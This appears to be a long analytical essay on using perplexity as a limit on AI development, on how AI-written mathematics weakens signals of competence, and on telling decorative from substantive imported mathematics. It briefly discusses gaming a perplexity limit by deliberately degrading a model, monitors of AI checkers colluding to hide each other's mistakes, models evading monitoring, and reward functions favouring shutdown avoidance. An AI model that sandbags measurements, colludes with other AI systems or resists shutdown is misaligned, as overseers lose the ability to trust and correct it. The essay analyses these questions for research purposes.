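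Suppose a model predicts a text of two tokens, giving the first a probability of 1/4 and the second 1/16. The probability of the whole text is 1/64, the same as if the model had given each token 1/8. Its perplexity is therefore 8, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or simply the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that they calculate it by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the token probabilities. Here that gives (1.39 + 2.77)/2 = 2.08, which is ln 8.

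OpenAI tested its models on its own unpublished code, which it had kept out of their training. Code is fairly predictable, so the losses are low. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, or from 2.7 to below 2.2 in perplexity. Over the same period, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems.

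Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At that loss, a model gives the correct next token an average probability of about one half, since ln 2 is 0.693. By Shannon's source coding theorem, which Pachocki cites, a program could then use the model's predictions to compress the code to about one bit per token. The theorem makes prediction and compression equivalent, but it doesn't connect either to intelligence or danger. For that connection, Pachocki relies on the record of past models, and he writes of the capabilities he expects, "I don't know what those capabilities will be."

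He proposes that companies agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on superintelligence in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

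In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

Some of the apparent change could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement affected the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the published scores may not correct for that.

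The same problem makes comparisons between companies unfair. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 130 has a loss of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they were not proposing an exact rule and that an adjustment was easy.

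It would be harder to stop companies from gaming the number. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could surely raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. For example, it could make the model spread a tenth of its probability evenly over every possible token. The probability of each correct token would fall by about a tenth, so the loss would rise by about −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.69 would then score about 0.80, although its ranking of the possible next tokens would stay the same. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other measures would be easier to game.

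### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called the loss an excellent research tool and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he said that the loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, that companies can shift it by changing their training or test format, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a second stage of training in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well.

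Kaplan illustrated the first drawback with OpenAI's models, comparing the loss with an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

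The capability index belongs to a competitor of OpenAI, but a separate study supports the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used Epoch AI's index to study models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially because a limit would give companies a new reason to focus on later training.

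Kaplan warns that this shift "may be a more dangerous path," as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). His concern is reasonable because specification gaming comes from rewarding outputs that score well, which pretraining does not do. However, his objection applies to a limit on perplexity alone, and Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements."

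The two scientists also can't compare their companies' scores directly, only the slopes of the curves, because each company tests on its own private code. Outside evaluators could run both companies' models on the same secret text, and Kaplan suggests a role for evaluators who work inside the companies.

oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to track several things together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer than perplexity to what people fear. But any company can calculate a loss on a fixed set of text, while nobody has an agreed unit for how well a model evades its monitors.

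## What mathematics signals once AI can write it

A model that predicts text well can also write mathematics, which changes what readers can infer from the mathematics in a paper. Until recently, few people could write fluent advanced mathematics without years of training, which also taught them to notice when an argument failed. Fluent mathematics was therefore some evidence that the author was competent, though the Bogdanov brothers got past expert referees with little more than the vocabulary.

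### Why the cost mattered

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how something costly can be informative even if it is useless. Suppose employers can't tell able applicants from the rest, but will pay $20,000 more to anyone with a certificate from a course that teaches nothing. The course costs an able person $10,000 in time and effort, and anyone else $30,000. Only able people take it, so employers can rely on the certificate. If an AI then does the coursework and the cost falls to $5,000 for everyone, everyone takes the course and employers learn nothing from the certificate. The certificate was a good signal because the course cost able people less than it cost others.

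In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis writes that solving a big conjecture used to be "a cryptographic proof that you had come up with a genuine conceptual innovation", meaning that it was easy to recognise and very hard to fake. Bessis solved a well-known conjecture himself before he left academia to found a machine learning company. He thinks his real achievement was a pair of definitions, one of which made the solution possible, but his standing rose because of the solution.

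The effect of cheap mathematics is easiest to see with numbers. These are invented for illustration:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers that contain fluent advanced mathematics | 60% | 90% |
| Unsound papers that contain it | 10% | 80% |
| Factor by which seeing it multiplies the odds of soundness | 6 | 1.1 |
| Chance that a paper containing it is sound, if half of all papers are | 86% | 53% |

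The factor is the first percentage divided by the second. A reader who kept the old habit of trust would be 86% confident in papers that deserve 53% confidence. Some readers probably would keep it, since participants in Eriksson's experiment gave credit for a meaningless equation.

Nobody has measured the real percentages, but an experiment from February 2026 suggests that sound and unsound AI proofs can look alike. Eleven mathematicians published ten research-level questions, and AI companies and others tried to answer them. Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt's estimate that six to eight of the questions received at least one correct answer. Many other answers were wrong, including some presented as checked by computer, and OpenAI did not know which of its own solutions were correct. Models have improved a great deal since then, so more of their proofs are correct, but the remaining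 errors are harder to spot.

### New rules at archives and forums

Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science usually post their papers on the arXiv server before peer review. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, says that AI has put in doubt the practical limit on how fast anyone can produce papers. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

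arXiv has tightened its rules three times. In late 2025, its computer science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted these types of paper, and ordinary research papers are unaffected. That exemption could reward adding decorative mathematics to an opinion about AI risk, because a theorem makes it look more like research.

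In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist. A study cited in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* found nearly 150,000 invented references in preprints from 2025. But a moderator can confirm that a reference is fake without reading the paper's argument, and removing the reference doesn't improve that argument.

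The third change, on 1 October, limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected ones. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that October still set a record, with 42,152 papers. Having fewer submissions may encourage authors to send their best work. In Spence's terms, though, the cap burdens careful and careless authors equally. Avasthi (2026) objects that it burdens fast, careful authors the most, because the volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science gets published.

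LessWrong automatically rejects some posts by new authors, including one in which Meewisse (2026) theorizes that intelligence consists of managing two streams of entropy, one from the senses and one from the brain's own models. The rejection notice includes what seems to be a standard checklist, with conditions such as not having developed the ideas in long chats with a language model and not offering "novel interpretations of physics". The notice doesn't show which condition the post failed, and the rejection is not evidence that an AI wrote it.

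The post has a problem no matter who wrote it. Meewisse insists that the theory is a thermodynamic claim, "not a metaphor", yet uses "entropy" for the variety of states in brain scans, for errors in prediction and for the strengthening of connections between brain cells. The post has no formula that would make these one quantity, let alone a thermodynamic one.

The forum also rejected an essay in which the mathematician alkjash encourages other mathematicians to work on AI safety. The stated reason was a ban on text that a language model had written, helped with or edited, and alkjash openly credits two models with helping. The essay is clear and informative. The rule may still be sensible for moderators who receive more theories than they can read, but it screens posts by how people produced them, so a rejection is weak evidence about whether the ideas are good.

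### Two mathematicians on what papers prove

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians and scholars of mathematics issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses. They warn that AI can produce arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. They want authors to disclose the tools they use and take sole responsibility for correctness.

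The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also accuses AI companies of borrowing the prestige of mathematics. It objects to publicity that treats success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning. A proof is excellent evidence that a model can prove theorems, but the model's judgment in a legal dispute is a separate question, which people can test directly.

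In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics. He holds that a paper's main purpose is to certify that a mathematician practised the subject and came to understand a piece of it completely, and that a paper no longer certifies this once AI can write it. He describes how Ronnie Cheng finished a paper in combinatorics and, before releasing it, gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. Danus wrote an equivalent proof without seeing Cheng's work. A mathematician who submitted an AI-written paper like this would have shown almost nothing about their own ability.

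Weinreich wants departments to reserve jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI, and expects the best mathematicians to avoid it to show their worth. But anyone can say that they wrote a paper unaided. His other proposal, to let any mathematician who demonstrates full understanding of a result become its co-owner, is harder to fake. Answering a sceptical audience's questions is much easier for someone who understands the proof, so this restores the difference in difficulty that Spence's theory requires. Weinreich admits that the process would be slow, since explaining one paper in full can take a whole graduate course.

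*Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) takes a different view from Weinreich's, though it is not a reply. Matt Baker has used AI to prove new theorems and thinks there is no going back. He agrees that the quality of someone's publications is becoming a poor guide to their ability. But he thinks journals should judge the mathematics itself, however much of it AI contributed, and leave hiring committees to find other ways of judging people.

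Baker's rule is the right one for a reader who wants to know whether a theorem is true. Weinreich's concern matters more when the theorem is about something outside mathematics, because an author who doesn't understand the proof can't say which assumption the result depends on, or what happens if that assumption fails.

### What a proof checker certifies

AI authorship is no reason to think a piece of mathematics is wrong. In 2026 AI systems disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart, and solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. An AI model also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which Weinreich says is easy to verify by hand. Readers need signals of competence only when they can't check the work themselves.

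Proof checkers such as Lean let people rely on proofs that they could never check by hand. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a reader doesn't need to trust the author.

The reader still has to understand the theorem's terms, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* points out. Those terms may not mean what they seem to. In Lean's standard library, for example, 1/0 = 0 is a theorem, because the library defines division by zero that way for convenience.

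Even when the definitions are what everyone expects, a certificate doesn't establish how the mathematics maps to real AI systems. A result alkjash mentions shows why. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more points whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own points will both defect.

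Now suppose that the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and that each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. Both will cooperate, which follows from Löb's theorem in logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and the statement will be true. The programs can prove this implication themselves, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove that both cooperate.

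A proof checker could certify every step of the theorem's proof, but that would not show that two language models with access to each other's parameters would cooperate. The programs in the theorem decide by searching for proofs, while a language model calculates probabilities for the next token and usually picks one partly at random. Nobody knows how to prove from billions of parameters what a large model will do in such a situation. alkjash recognises this, and writes only that agents could be legible and deterministic enough for such proofs.

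"Cooperate" is also just the label of an option. The proof would be the same if the two programs were AI systems that a company had assigned to check each other's work, and cooperating meant hiding each other's mistakes.

The theorem behind Fadli's Second Law of Intelligence would pass a proof checker, but that wouldn't show whether the theorem's assumption about entropy production is true of a trained model.

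### Jacob Tsimerman's medal

Readers who can't check an argument often consider who is making it. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. At a press conference afterwards, he said he would work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. Weinreich describes the move as an academic leave.

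The medal is strong evidence that Tsimerman can solve very hard problems. He did much of the work behind it before AI could have helped significantly, so it is still a reliable signal of his own ability. A medal awarded in 2030 may be harder to interpret. His medal is also evidence that he can learn a new subject. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes how he used tools from one area of geometry in another and, with two colleagues, proved a conjecture from the 1970s. Both abilities should help with his plan to prove that systems of many AI agents won't act in unintended ways.

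But the medal is much weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is. The part of the citation quoted in the Harvard Mathematics Department's *Jacob Tsimerman Receives 2026 Fields Medal* (2026) concerns geometry and arithmetic. Serge Lang was also an eminent number theorist, and he was wrong about HIV. Tsimerman's 2025 paper with Andrew Critch, on ways that AI could kill everyone, is a better guide to his views on AI risk because readers can assess its arguments.

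Tsimerman also told Quanta Magazine that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He knows what makes a problem hard, which is relevant to this prediction. He had also stopped taking graduate students, and giving up something valuable is a fairly good sign that he means what he says, though it can't show that he is right. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, expects the mathematical community to "emerge stronger and more resilient than before", so people who defer to Fields medallists still have to decide which one to believe.

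Tsimerman's move to OpenAI is no evidence that the company's systems are safe. A medallist might join because he trusts a company's precautions or because he thinks they need a lot of work, and Tsimerman has called the risks "super high". If he publishes a theorem about AI agents, his record will be a good reason to expect the proof to be correct. He will still need to study real agents to judge whether they satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and that should be easier at OpenAI than in a mathematics department.

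## Tests for telling substantive from decorative mathematics

Philosophers of science have long asked when mathematics from one subject can support a claim about another. Most of their examples come from physics and biology, where the outcome is already known. Readers can use their answers to decide what to ask about newer theories.

### What makes an import work

In the 1960s the British philosopher Mary Hesse studied analogies such as the comparison of a gas to a box of billiard balls. She called the properties they share, such as motion and collision, the positive analogy, and those they don't share, such as the colour of the balls, the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties that nobody has checked yet.

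Scientists make discoveries in the neutral part of an analogy. CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models* quotes Hesse as saying that one of the main functions of an analogy is to suggest extensions of a theory. In 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the billiard-ball picture to calculate that a gas's viscosity doesn't depend on its density. A denser gas has more molecules to carry momentum, but each travels less far before it hits another, and the two effects cancel. The result surprised Maxwell, and his own experiments later confirmed it. Fadli skipped testing the idea by experiment when he assumed that an AI system's entropy never falls by itself.

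Interpreting, the last of Bueno and Colyvan's three steps (after mapping and deriving), takes knowledge of the thing being modelled as well as running the mapping backwards. Suppose someone throws a ball upwards at 10 metres per second from a roof 15 metres high. Its height after t seconds is roughly 15 + 10t − 5t², which is zero at t = 3 and also at t = −1. Everyone discards the second answer because they know the ball was not in flight a second before the throw.

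The philosophers Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers add that researchers who borrow equations usually borrow ideas with them. They study "model templates", which combine a mathematical structure with a general idea of what it describes and the questions it is usually used to answer. For example, the Kuramoto model describes many oscillators that each have their own rhythm and affect one another's timing. Anyone who applies it to a new subject also brings in the idea of synchronisation, and has to ask whether anything in that subject synchronises.

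Humphreys (2019) argues that scientists can make such transfers explicit, without relying on a vague sense of similarity. One of his examples is the Lotka–Volterra model. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, recounts how Alfred Lotka proposed equations of this kind for chemical reactions in 1910, and Vito Volterra used them for fish in 1926. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, they are

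dx/dt = ax − bxy and dy/dt = kxy − my.

Over a full cycle, the prey population averages m/k and the predator population averages a/b. Fishing that removes both at a rate h lowers a by h and raises m by h. If a = 1, b = 0.01, k = 0.005 and m = 0.5, both populations average 100. With h = 0.2, the prey average rises to 140 and the predator average falls to 80. Fishing therefore favors the prey over the predators, which agrees with the biologist Umberto D'Ancona's earlier finding that predators in the Adriatic flourished when the First World War interrupted fishing.

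### Seven questions

These ideas suggest seven questions about any piece of imported mathematics.

1. Does every term have a counterpart in the new subject? In Volterra's equations, m is the rate at which predators die without prey.
2. Do the theorem's assumptions hold there? If the argument counts possibilities, its author needs a reason for counting them that way.
3. Are the steps valid, and do the numbers stay within their bounds?
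4. Does the conclusion fail if someone removes the mathematics? What matters is whether it loses real support, because an exact figure from an irrelevant equation had none to lose.
5. Can anyone measure the key quantity independently of the theory? D'Ancona could count fish without using Volterra's equations.
6. Could a result have counted against the claim?
7. Is the conclusion in words no stronger than the theorem?

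The fourth question separates substantive from decorative mathematics. The others help a reader answer it and find mathematics that is essential to an argument but wrong.

### The free energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has spent about two decades developing the free energy principle. It holds, roughly, that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were forming beliefs about them. Researchers have applied it to brains, bacteria, plants and the earth's climate. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues found in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) that the number of papers about the principle was doubling every few years.

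The free energy here is a tool from statistics. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues introduce the underlying problem in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with a shopper who knocks on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. Suppose that half of all watermelons are ripe, and that 80% of ripe ones and 20% of unripe ones sound hollow. A watermelon that sounds hollow then has a 0.8 probability of being ripe.

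In harder problems, nobody can calculate the right probabilities directly. Statisticians instead start with a guess, q, and adjust it to lower

F = −ln p(sound) + D(q‖p).

The first term, the surprisal, measures how unexpected the sound was. D measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities, p, as it did for Qian's gambler. Half of all watermelons sound hollow, so the surprisal is ln 2, or 0.69. If the shopper guesses that the melon is ripe with probability 0.5, F is 0.92. If she changes her guess to 0.8, F falls to 0.69, its minimum. The method is useful because statisticians can calculate F without knowing either term separately. Andrews points out that this F has the same form as a free energy in physics but is not a physical quantity.

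Applying the method to a living thing requires a boundary between inside and outside. Friston uses a Markov blanket, the same idea that Critch used for the employee and her boss. Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives them no more information about the inside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside doesn't directly affect, and active states, which the outside doesn't directly affect.

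*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) uses a mercury thermometer as an example. The air temperature is the external state, the height of the column is the internal state, and the temperature and volume of the mercury form the blanket. If you know the volume, the air temperature tells you nothing more about the height. Each height also corresponds to a range of likely air temperatures, so one can describe the column as holding a belief about the air. According to the principle, a thing's internal states also change, on average, in the direction that lowers F, as if the thing were doing statistics.

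### Boundaries in a model and in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the term "Markov blanket" has changed meaning since the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it in the 1980s for networks of variables in a statistical model. Suppose that in such a model rainfall sets the level of a river, and the level sets the flood damage. The river level is then a Markov blanket between rain and damage, though it isn't the edge of any object. If the modeller adds that rain also leaks through roofs, the level is no longer a blanket, although nothing about the river has changed.

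Bruineberg and colleagues call a blanket of this kind a Pearl blanket, and use "Friston blanket" for one that is supposed to be a real boundary, such as a cell membrane. They think supporters of the principle face a dilemma. Pearl blankets are sound mathematics but can't show where a mind or an organism ends. Friston blankets might, but only with extra assumptions about real boundaries, and those assumptions then support the conclusion. Bruineberg and colleagues add that the principle can seem to a layperson "steeped in unassailable mathematical justification".

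*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) accepts the distinction between a modelling tool and a real boundary, but argues that it is too sharp because the two lie on a continuum. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) rejects the charge of confusing a map with its territory, on the grounds that the principle describes things that themselves model their surroundings. This is a reasonable way to describe a brain, but if a thermometer also satisfies the mathematics, then satisfying it is weak evidence that something has a mind.

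### Does the proof work?

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of a blanket in Friston's papers. Under one, the inside and outside don't directly influence each other, and under the other, they are statistically independent once the blanket's state is fixed. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other. One of their examples has a single variable each for the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside. The inside and outside don't directly influence each other, but the paper's figures imply that they still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the two blanket variables, the senses and actions, are held fixed.

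They also found a counterexample to the central lemma, in which the motion of a thing's internal states is written as a descent in free energy. They showed that even where the lemma holds, the supposed belief can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. They did not conclude that the general idea was worthless, and their objections don't affect researchers who simply assume an agent that minimises free energy.

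Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They accepted that early versions had left out a condition, that influences between the parts must be sparse in a particular way, and said that the counterexamples didn't meet it. They also argued that the size of the error in a belief doesn't matter if it is the same everywhere, because the motion is then unchanged. That is true of the motion, but the belief is still wrong, just as a thermometer with its scale painted ten degrees too high gives a wrong reading even though its mercury moves normally.

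Friston and colleagues added that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. Aguilera and colleagues examined that average in some of the simplest systems, in which the parts influence one another weakly and in proportion to their size. The conditions for the principle held only in a narrow range of cases, chiefly when an organism and its environment affect each other symmetrically, which living things and their environments usually don't.

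They also found that the average flow can be a poor guide to what a system does. Suppose, for example, that y changes at the rate 3b − y and the blanket state b changes at the rate −y − b, with equal random noise in both. Without the noise, both would spiral in towards zero. Over the long run, y averages b/3 for any given b. When b is 3, y therefore averages 1, and its average rate of change is 9 − 1 = 8, away from zero. But b is falling at the same time, so y does not keep growing as that average would imply.

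Among the replies from supporters, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) praised the critique but argued that it had misinterpreted surprisal and free energy. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) accepted most of the derivations and proposed a version based on a system's whole path instead of its state at one moment. Aguilera and colleagues replied in *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* that there were now several technical theories and that they had addressed one of them. When an author cites the principle to support a claim, readers therefore have to ask which version the author means and whether anyone has checked its assumptions for the system in question.

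### A framework with no content

Andrews defends the free energy principle by agreeing with its harshest critics that it is empty. Andrews separates a model's structure (its equations) from its construal (what a scientist takes the equations to describe). The principle is only a structure, so asking whether it is true makes no more sense than asking whether Volterra's equations are true before anyone has used them to describe fish populations. Scientists can test particular models built with the principle, but they have to judge each one separately. Andrews thinks that even very idealised models can help scientists develop more detailed ones.

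This is the best defence of the principle, but if the principle has no content, it can't make a theory about neurons or plants any more credible. Aguilera and colleagues observe that such theories "derive a substantial amount of their intellectual and rhetorical support" from the principle's mathematics, which they shouldn't do on Andrews's account.

Friston claims more than Andrews does. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, he writes that brain activity can be described exactly as inference at a suitable scale, just as an astronomer can treat the moon exactly as a sphere. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff answers in *Response to Karl Friston* that the description is exact only under idealised conditions. He compares the free energy principle to Galileo's claim that a ball rolling down one side of a bowl will reach the same height on the other.

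Galileo's case suggests that a good idealisation should predict behaviour more accurately as conditions approach the ideal. Anyone can polish the bowl and see the ball come closer to its starting height. Aguilera and colleagues ran a similar test in the most favourable case they had found, with very little noise and an agent that observed its environment without affecting it. The predicted and actual behaviour still diverged. That counts against the version they tested, though not necessarily against later ones.

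AI safety researchers have had the same argument. Steven Byrnes, in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, though he notes that any proved theorem is one too. *a reply to byrnes on the free energy principle* defends it as a mathematical structure for building models, and cites DishBrain, an experiment in which neurons in a dish played Pong. The neurons received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and an unpredictable one when they missed, and their play improved. The principle helped inspire that design, which is a real benefit. But the reply accepts that it should be possible to explain the result without the principle, so the experiment doesn't confirm the principle.

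Whether the mathematics of the free energy principle is substantive depends on the claim it is used to support. Lowering variational free energy, F, is an established way to approximate probabilities, and the mathematics is substantive there because the method consists of it. Until someone shows that living things satisfy the conditions the mathematics assumes, it adds little support to the claim that every living thing infers the state of its surroundings, though Friston and his colleagues would disagree.

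### Eight earlier cases

The seven questions give these verdicts on earlier cases:

| Claim | In favour of the mathematics | Against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility behaves like energy | Slopes of utility give exchange rates | Nothing acceptable corresponds to conservation | Decorative; historians dispute its influence |
| The Black–Scholes formula prices options | Traders can compare it with market prices | Volatility isn't constant | Substantive |
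| A cusp describes prison riots | Later methods made it testable | Nobody had shown that a potential exists | Decorative when published; disputed |
| People flourish above a positivity ratio of 2.9013 | The figure is precise enough to refute | The equations have no link to emotions | Decorative |
| Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown | The proof is valid and exposes a hidden assumption | The count depends on how someone lists the states | Disputed |
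| An AI system's ethical entropy rises without correction | The definition is clear enough to check | Complete devotion to a wrong goal scores zero | Decorative |
| The learning coefficient tracks stages of training | Compression gives a separate check | Developers don't train networks by Bayesian updating | Substantive; disputed as an explanation of generalisation |
| Companies can calculate a Compton constant | A published calculation would expose its assumptions | No agreed theory combines the risks | Decorative so far; disputed |

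The options formula fails the question about assumptions and is still substantive, so adding up passes and failures would be a mistake.

### Testing the tests

A reader who insisted on rigor might have rejected early calculus. To find the slope of x², Isaac Newton increased x by a tiny amount o, which changes x² by 2xo + o². He divided by o to get 2x + o, and then dropped the o to leave 2x. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that o can't be nonzero when Newton divides by it and zero afterwards. He was right, and mathematicians didn't fully repair the argument until the nineteenth century. Meanwhile astronomers used calculus to predict the motions of planets correctly.

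Successful predictions can therefore make up for a faulty proof. Theories about AI systems that don't exist yet can't have such successes, so they depend more on valid steps and plausible assumptions. Researchers can still repair them, as Friston and colleagues tried to do with their own theory by adding the missing condition. A verdict on a young theory should apply to a particular version and be revised if the theory changes.

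Demanding a counterpart for every term can also be a mistake. In 1928 the physicist Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that had solutions with negative energy. They matched nothing known at the time, and it would have been natural to discard them, like the solution in which the ball lands at −1 second. Dirac eventually took them as a sign of a new particle, the positron, which Carl Anderson found in 1932. In Hesse's terms, those solutions belonged to the neutral analogy. An author can reasonably leave a term without a counterpart if they say so and don't yet rely on the term as evidence.

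Some models aren't meant to describe any particular case. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined people on a grid who move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even if everyone is content to be in a local minority, the grid can become heavily segregated. Schelling didn't measure people's preferences in any real city, so he couldn't show why any given city was segregated. But his model does show that segregation doesn't prove people want it. The mathematics is substantive in supporting that modest conclusion, which would have been hard to establish by argument alone.

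The most serious problem is that nobody has tested whether independent judges reach the same verdicts with these seven questions. Competent readers can disagree about this kind of work. In the open reviews of *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, one referee found it unclear what was new and thought the paper unsuitable for publication as it stood. Another called the exchange between Friston's team and Biehl's an example of scholarly discussion with very positive results.

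Readers would probably agree most on whether the steps are valid, since two people can check the same arithmetic. They would probably agree less on whether the conclusion still holds without the mathematics, because they may not agree on what the conclusion is.

Simple percentages could make agreement look better than it is. If two judges each call 80% of papers decorative, they would agree on 68% of them by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so agreement on 75% would be unimpressive.

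The table isn't a fair trial of the questions either, because critics had already examined its cases and their criticisms helped suggest the questions. A better trial would use new papers whose claims researchers could check later. Half of the judges could read versions with the same mathematics but the opposite conclusion about AI risk, which would show whether people apply the questions more strictly to claims they dislike.
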